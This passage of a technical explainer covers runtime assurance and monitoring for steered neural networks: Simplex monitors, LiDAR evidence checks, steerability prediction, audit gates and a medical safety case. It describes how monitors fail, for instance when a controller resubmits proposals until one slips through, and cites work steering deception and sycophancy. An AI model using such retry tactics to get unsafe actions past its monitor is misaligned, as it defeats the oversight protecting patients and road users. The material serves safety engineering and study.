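If the developer knows how the population has changed, they can use a version of conformal risk control that gives more weight to calibration cases resembling the new ones. Otherwise, they need at least a limit on the size of the change. Suppose a system has a proven failure rate of at most 1%, and a new camera then supplies 5% of the photographs while the rest stay as before. The system could fail on every photograph from the new camera, so the overall failure rate could be almost 6%. If the proven failure rate were at most 0.1%, a new camera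 that supplied just one photograph in a thousand could double the failure rate.

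## Can a system be assured when its steering is not?

None of the methods so far can prove that a large steered model will give acceptable answers on inputs unlike those its developers tested. Engineers who face the same problem with aircraft and robots often leave the complicated component unproved and get the guarantee from a simpler component that can override it.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a system called Auto GCAS saved a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up, none of which required identifying the cause of the dive.

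### An untrusted controller and a trusted monitor

This approach, runtime assurance, uses three components. The primary controller does the job, and it can be a person or a neural network. A runtime monitor checks each action that the primary controller proposes. A backup controller takes over if the proposed action could be unsafe. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule for the simplest version, called Simplex, which amounts to

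action = the primary controller's choice, if the predicted next state is recoverable; otherwise the backup's choice.

A state is recoverable if the backup can still take over and keep the system safe. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no backup can prevent the crash. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns learned control of radio networks, calls it a common error to confuse "safe so far" with "recoverable". A monitor that waits until the state is no longer recoverable acts too late.

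If the monitor and backup are correct, the system stays safe whatever the primary controller does. A developer could then change the steering strength without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers should still have some confidence in the primary controller, because runtime assurance adds to that confidence and does not replace it.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee is independent of the primary controller only if every action goes through the monitor. A hospital would break this rule if its screens showed doctors the classifier's verdict before the monitor had approved it.

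Repeated attempts also raise the chance that the monitor approves an unsafe proposal. Suppose a monitor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals, and the primary controller submits a new proposal after each rejection. If all its proposals are unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is about 40% within ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% within 50. Wan and colleagues prove that the monitor must limit the chance that its whole set of approved actions contains an unsafe one, rather than just its error rate on a single proposal.

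### Making the complex component supply the evidence

A monitor for a self-driving car has to know where the obstacles are. If it gets this information from a steered pedestrian detector, the safety proof still has to cover the detector. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that giving the monitor its own perception system does not solve the problem either. The monitor should be simple enough to verify, but it should also prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions without braking unnecessarily, which seems to require perception software too complex to verify.

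Their solution relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The main controller has to submit evidence with each proposed action, and a small monitor checks the evidence. (Jackson and colleagues call this evidence a certificate, but it supports a single action and is not a certificate in the sense of section 1.)

Their main example uses LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. In falling snow, some pulses bounce off snowflakes close to the car. The controller identifies these reflections, discards them and submits the remaining points as evidence that the lane is clear. In the design, the scanner signs its readings digitally, so the controller can choose which points to submit but can't invent any. The monitor makes three checks:

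- Distance: every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
- Spread: the points reach the edges of the lane on both sides, and the top and bottom of the area that has to be clear.
- Density: the gaps between neighbouring points are below set limits.

A pulse that returns from far away must have had a clear path. If all three checks pass, any object within the stopping distance is therefore small enough, in width or in height, to fit between the pulses. The monitor doesn't have to recognise snow, because if the controller discards points from a real obstacle, it leaves a gap and the density check fails.

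Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted the evidence when only confetti was ahead. When they altered the controller to discard the cables' points as well as the confetti's, the monitor rejected the evidence. They also proved by hand that the monitor's code performs the checks correctly, and used an automatic prover to confirm, for up to 100 points, that the checks rule out an obstacle.

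The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162, although 2,064 of those belong to two general-purpose libraries. The saving would be much larger if the controller contained a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights as well as its code.

The guarantee does not establish that the road is clear. A tall, thin pole could fit between the scanner's points, and the monitor treats a paper bag like a falling rock of the same size. The guarantee also depends on the scanner, the brakes and the low-level controls working. The controller must also be able to justify its actions with checkable evidence, which a single network that turns images directly into movements may be unable to provide.

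### Giving the controller a range instead of a single estimate

A car's stopping distance depends on how well its tyres grip the road, and this may have to be estimated from camera images. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) combines a certificate for the image classifier with a controller that tolerates uncertainty about grip.

The classifier labels the weather or road surface, and each label stands for a range of cornering stiffness, which measures the sideways force the tyres provide. The range is 80,000 to 120,000 newtons per radian for sunny weather and 20,000 to 40,000 for snow. The controller then picks a speed and settings that keep the car stable for every value in the range.

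Randomized smoothing (section 8) limits how far an attacker can shift the label. Yang and colleagues allow the label to change, but only towards caution. If the true label is rain, an attack within the certified radius may change the predicted label to snow but not to sunny.

The stability theorem does not cover this step, because it assumes that the range contains the true stiffness, and the range for snow does not contain the true value for a sunny road. The paper argues informally that the controller would only be more cautious, which is plausible.

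A second version estimates the stiffness directly and gives the controller an interval around the estimate. Its theorem assumes a known limit on the estimate's error when there is no attack. In tests on three road-image datasets, attacks raised the ordinary system's instability score from 0 to 200, while the smoothed system stayed at 0 and drove at about the same speed as before.

A steered road classifier could replace the ordinary one, since smoothing also applies to steered networks (section 8). Yang and colleagues did not test this, and the developer would still have to establish the limit on the error with steering on.

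### Emergency braking, diagnosis and medical advice

Runtime assurance needs a safety property that the monitor can check during operation, a safe fallback, and enough time to switch to it. Emergency braking comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The monitor can measure the distance to the nearest obstacle with LiDAR or radar and compare it with the stopping distance. Steering a camera network does not affect these sensors, so the monitor can still brake if the steered detector from section 5 misses a person in a shiny raincoat.

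The time condition fails if the sensor detects the obstacle too late. At 30 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 62 metres to stop. If the monitor starts this process 40 metres from the obstacle, the car hits it at about 19 metres per second. If ice limits braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 231 metres to stop. A child who runs into the lane from between parked cars may already be too close for the car to stop in time.

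The fallback can also be dangerous. Braking hard for a paper bag on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the fallback doesn't have to do everything the primary controller does. A fallback that can only slow and stop the car is acceptable if stopping is safe at that moment.

The steered skin classifier usually has a good fallback, because the system can refer the patient to a doctor. There is normally time for this, since a suspicious mole can wait a few days. A collapsed lung may need treatment sooner, so a chest X-ray classifier could fail the time condition if the queue is long.

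The difficult part is finding a property that the monitor can check. It can check that the photograph is sharp and that the mole is in the frame, but a sharp photograph can still be misdiagnosed. "This mole is harmless" is the diagnosis itself, and confirming it usually requires a biopsy because no simple calculation on the photograph can do so.

A theorem by Wan and colleagues shows that a more sophisticated monitor would not always help. If a monitor cannot distinguish two situations that require different decisions, its chance of wrongly approving in one plus its chance of needlessly refusing in the other is at least 1. Suppose some melanomas look exactly like harmless moles in a photograph. A monitor that approves the verdict "benign" for 90% of those moles will also approve it for at least 90% of those melanomas. Only more information, such as a second type of image or the patient's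 history, can reduce the combined error.

Free-text medical advice can fail all three conditions. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) explain in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that rules such as "avoid medical advice" are hard to turn into tests that software can apply reliably. Existing systems can guarantee that an answer has the right format, but many of the components that judge its content are learned and make mistakes.

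Refusing to answer or giving a stock reply is not always a safe fallback. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a system that offers calming techniques in a clinic waiting room but makes people more distressed because its advice is too generic. A refusal could also discourage someone with chest pain from seeking help.

Holding back each answer until the monitor has checked it may not leave enough time to prevent harm, because harm can build up over a conversation in which every answer looks acceptable by itself. By the time the monitor detects it, the person has already read the earlier answers and may have acted on them.

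Ramnauth and colleagues' system, Grounded Observer, checks each draft against the conversation so far and can block it, redirect the conversation or ask the model for another draft. They used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They do not claim an absolute formal guarantee. Each new draft is another chance for a harmful answer to pass the check, so developers should limit the number of drafts and measure how often harmful answers get through when all of them are used.

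### Predicting from the first tokens whether steering will work

A monitor for the edit itself would check whether steering had its intended effect on a particular input. *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, published in June 2026, tests whether software can predict this before the model finishes its answer. The researchers steered three language models with 1.7 to 3 billion weights towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or writing like a caring friend, and generated 1.4 million answers at a range of steering strengths. Another language model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer makes sense). Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

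Their predictor, SteerBoost, generates the first few tokens with steering, then runs the same tokens through the model without steering and compares the activations at several layers. Because the tokens are identical, any difference must come from the steering. A set of decision trees then predicts which of the three labels the full answer would get.

Macro-F1 combines how many members of each class a predictor finds with how often its predictions of that class are right, then averages over the classes. A perfect predictor scores 1. With difference-of-means vectors, SteerBoost's macro-F1 was about 0.80 on concepts from its training data and about 0.72 on new ones. With vectors from a linear probe, it scored 0.68 to 0.74 on training concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on new ones.

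SteerBoost detected 87% to 93% of the over-steered answers, so 7% to 13% would get past a monitor that relied on it. It also misclassified 20% to 37% of the successful answers as under-steered, and the monitor would needlessly hold those back. These rates come from tests in which only 11% to 23% of the answers were successful, depending on the model and method.

Even a perfect SteerBoost would not be a safety monitor, because a "successful" answer only has to be coherent and show the concept. A fluent answer that recommends the wrong dose in the voice of a caring friend would count as a success.

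SteerBoost is more useful for choosing the steering strength. It ranked the candidate strengths by predicted success and tried up to 20 of them for each prompt, stopping when the labelling model accepted an answer. This achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search with about 11% of the tokens. But retrying until a fallible model accepts an answer favours answers that the model wrongly accepts, as in the example from Wan and colleagues. The same labelling model also measured the success rate, so any answers it wrongly accepted were counted as successes.

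### Audit gates set in advance

Developers can also audit a steering vector before deploying it. *SteerCheck*, from August 2026, tests whether a vector's effect is specific to its concept or whether other directions would have much the same effect. The researchers fixed the pass marks, called gates, before they saw the corresponding results. This prevents a developer from changing a gate until the vector passes.

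The audit first adjusts the strength of every direction so that each one disturbs the model's answers to unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The main test used a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with mistaken users. The researchers compared it on 128 questions with 320 directions of each of three types:

- completely random directions
- random combinations of the eight directions along which activations vary most
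- directions built from the same calibration pairs as the real vector, but with each pair's difference reversed at random

The real vector's average effect was 4.23. None of the 640 directions of the first two types matched it, but four of the 320 with random reversals did. That gave an adjusted p-value of 0.016. The gate required a value below 0.01, so the vector failed this part.

The gate also examined the questions on which steering worked worst. The seventh-smallest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so steering pushed the wrong way on at least seven questions. The vector failed this part of the gate against all three types of direction. The researchers had not measured how easily a good vector could pass it, so they treat the result as a failure to prove specificity, not as proof that the vector lacks it.

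Other vectors did pass the full gate. One that made the model continue English text in French passed on both Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and one meant to reduce toxic language passed on DeepSeek but not on Qwen. None of these passes held under slightly weaker statistical assumptions.

The most useful test for a developer may be the simplest one, which is to pair questions in which the user is wrong with questions in which the user is right. In the researchers' version, steering improved the score for all four combinations of model and measure when the user was wrong, but lowered it for three of them when the user was right. The models seem to have become more likely to contradict people in general, which a test with only mistaken users would have missed.

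In free-form answers, human raters found that steering led DeepSeek to correct mistaken users, but the gain on Qwen was too small to pass. The automatic judge had a macro-F1 of 0.56, below the required 0.80, so the researchers did not use its ratings to confirm any results.

The researchers don't present SteerCheck as a safety guarantee (section 1). Its gates test why a vector works on a sample of questions, for particular models and layers. A vector that passes every gate could still cause harm on the next input, and one that fails could be harmless.

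### When the monitor reads the edited activations

A probe on the model's activations can serve as a monitor that takes little computation, but steering may change the quantity that the probe measures. Suppose a monitor for the two-number classifier in section 1 measures each activation's extent along v = (0.6, 0.8) and refers the patient to a doctor if the reading is above 3. Before steering, the readings are 4.8 and 7.6 for the two ruler photographs and 4.0 for the melanoma at (4, 2), so the monitor refers all three. After the edit adds −5v, the readings are −0.2, 2.6 and −1.0, so the monitor refers none of them, even though the classifier now labels the melanoma benign.

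Placing the monitor before the edit restores the original readings, but those readings can't show whether the edit worked. The monitor could instead read a later layer, if the developer trains and tests it on steered activations. SteerBoost does something similar, which is why the edit doesn't stop it from working.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used the same directions to detect and steer three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: deception, sycophancy and awareness that the stakes are high. They separately measured whether steering changed the model's perception of a behaviour and whether it brought out the behaviour. The two results sometimes contradicted each other. A monitor that tracks only the model's perception could therefore report that steering had worked when the behaviour hadn't changed.

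A monitor that shares layers with the classifier can also fail when the classifier does. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of patients and the monitor misses 10% of those errors, 0.1% of patients get an undetected wrong result. But if a new camera distorts the features that both components use, the classifier may make more errors and the monitor may miss all of them. The VS2 gate in section 2 reads the same activations as the edit, and on satellite images it let through cases that steering made worse. A separate sensor, as in the LiDAR example, is less likely to fail for the same reason as the classifier.

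### A safety case for the skin classifier

A safety case breaks a top claim about a system into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Jackson and colleagues compare it to a chain in which every link needs a justification and the links together must imply the top claim. Suppose a clinic wants to use the steered skin classifier, with referral to a doctor as the fallback. The top claim of its safety case could be that at most 1% of melanomas get the verdict "benign" without a doctor's review.

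| Subclaim | Evidence | Available now? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic runs exactly the version that the supplier tested | Record of the weights, layer, vector, strength and ruler detector | Yes |
| The system misses at most 1% of melanomas photographed without a ruler | 368 such melanomas, drawn at random from the clinic's patients, with none missed | Yes, but slow to collect |
| The system misses at most 1% of melanomas photographed with a ruler | Another 368, with none missed | Yes, but slow to collect |
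| A doctor sees every referred patient in time | Audit of the clinic's appointments | Yes |
| The system refers the patient when a photograph is unlike those in the tests | A monitor that catches the classifier's errors on new cameras, skin tones and objects | No |

Bounding each miss rate takes 368 cases, instead of the 299 in section 8, because the two bounds share the 5% allowance for error. If 2% of patients have melanoma and half the photographs contain a ruler, the clinic would need about 37,000 patients. The table leaves out false alarms on harmless moles, which the clinic would want to limit separately, since preventing them was the reason for steering.

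The subclaim about unfamiliar photographs lacks evidence. Statistical tests don't cover such photographs (section 8), so the safety case depends on a monitor to recognise them. SteerBoost predicts whether small language models will show a concept, and the VS2 gate has not been tested on medical images. A detector for unfamiliar images could help, but the clinic would have to show that the detector responds to the changes that make the steered classifier fail, including changes nobody has thought of.

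The clinic would not need this subclaim if a doctor reviewed every "benign" verdict. The top claim would then hold however badly the steering worked, as long as the reviews took place. But the classifier would no longer reduce the number of photographs doctors have to examine, and could only help decide which patients they see first.
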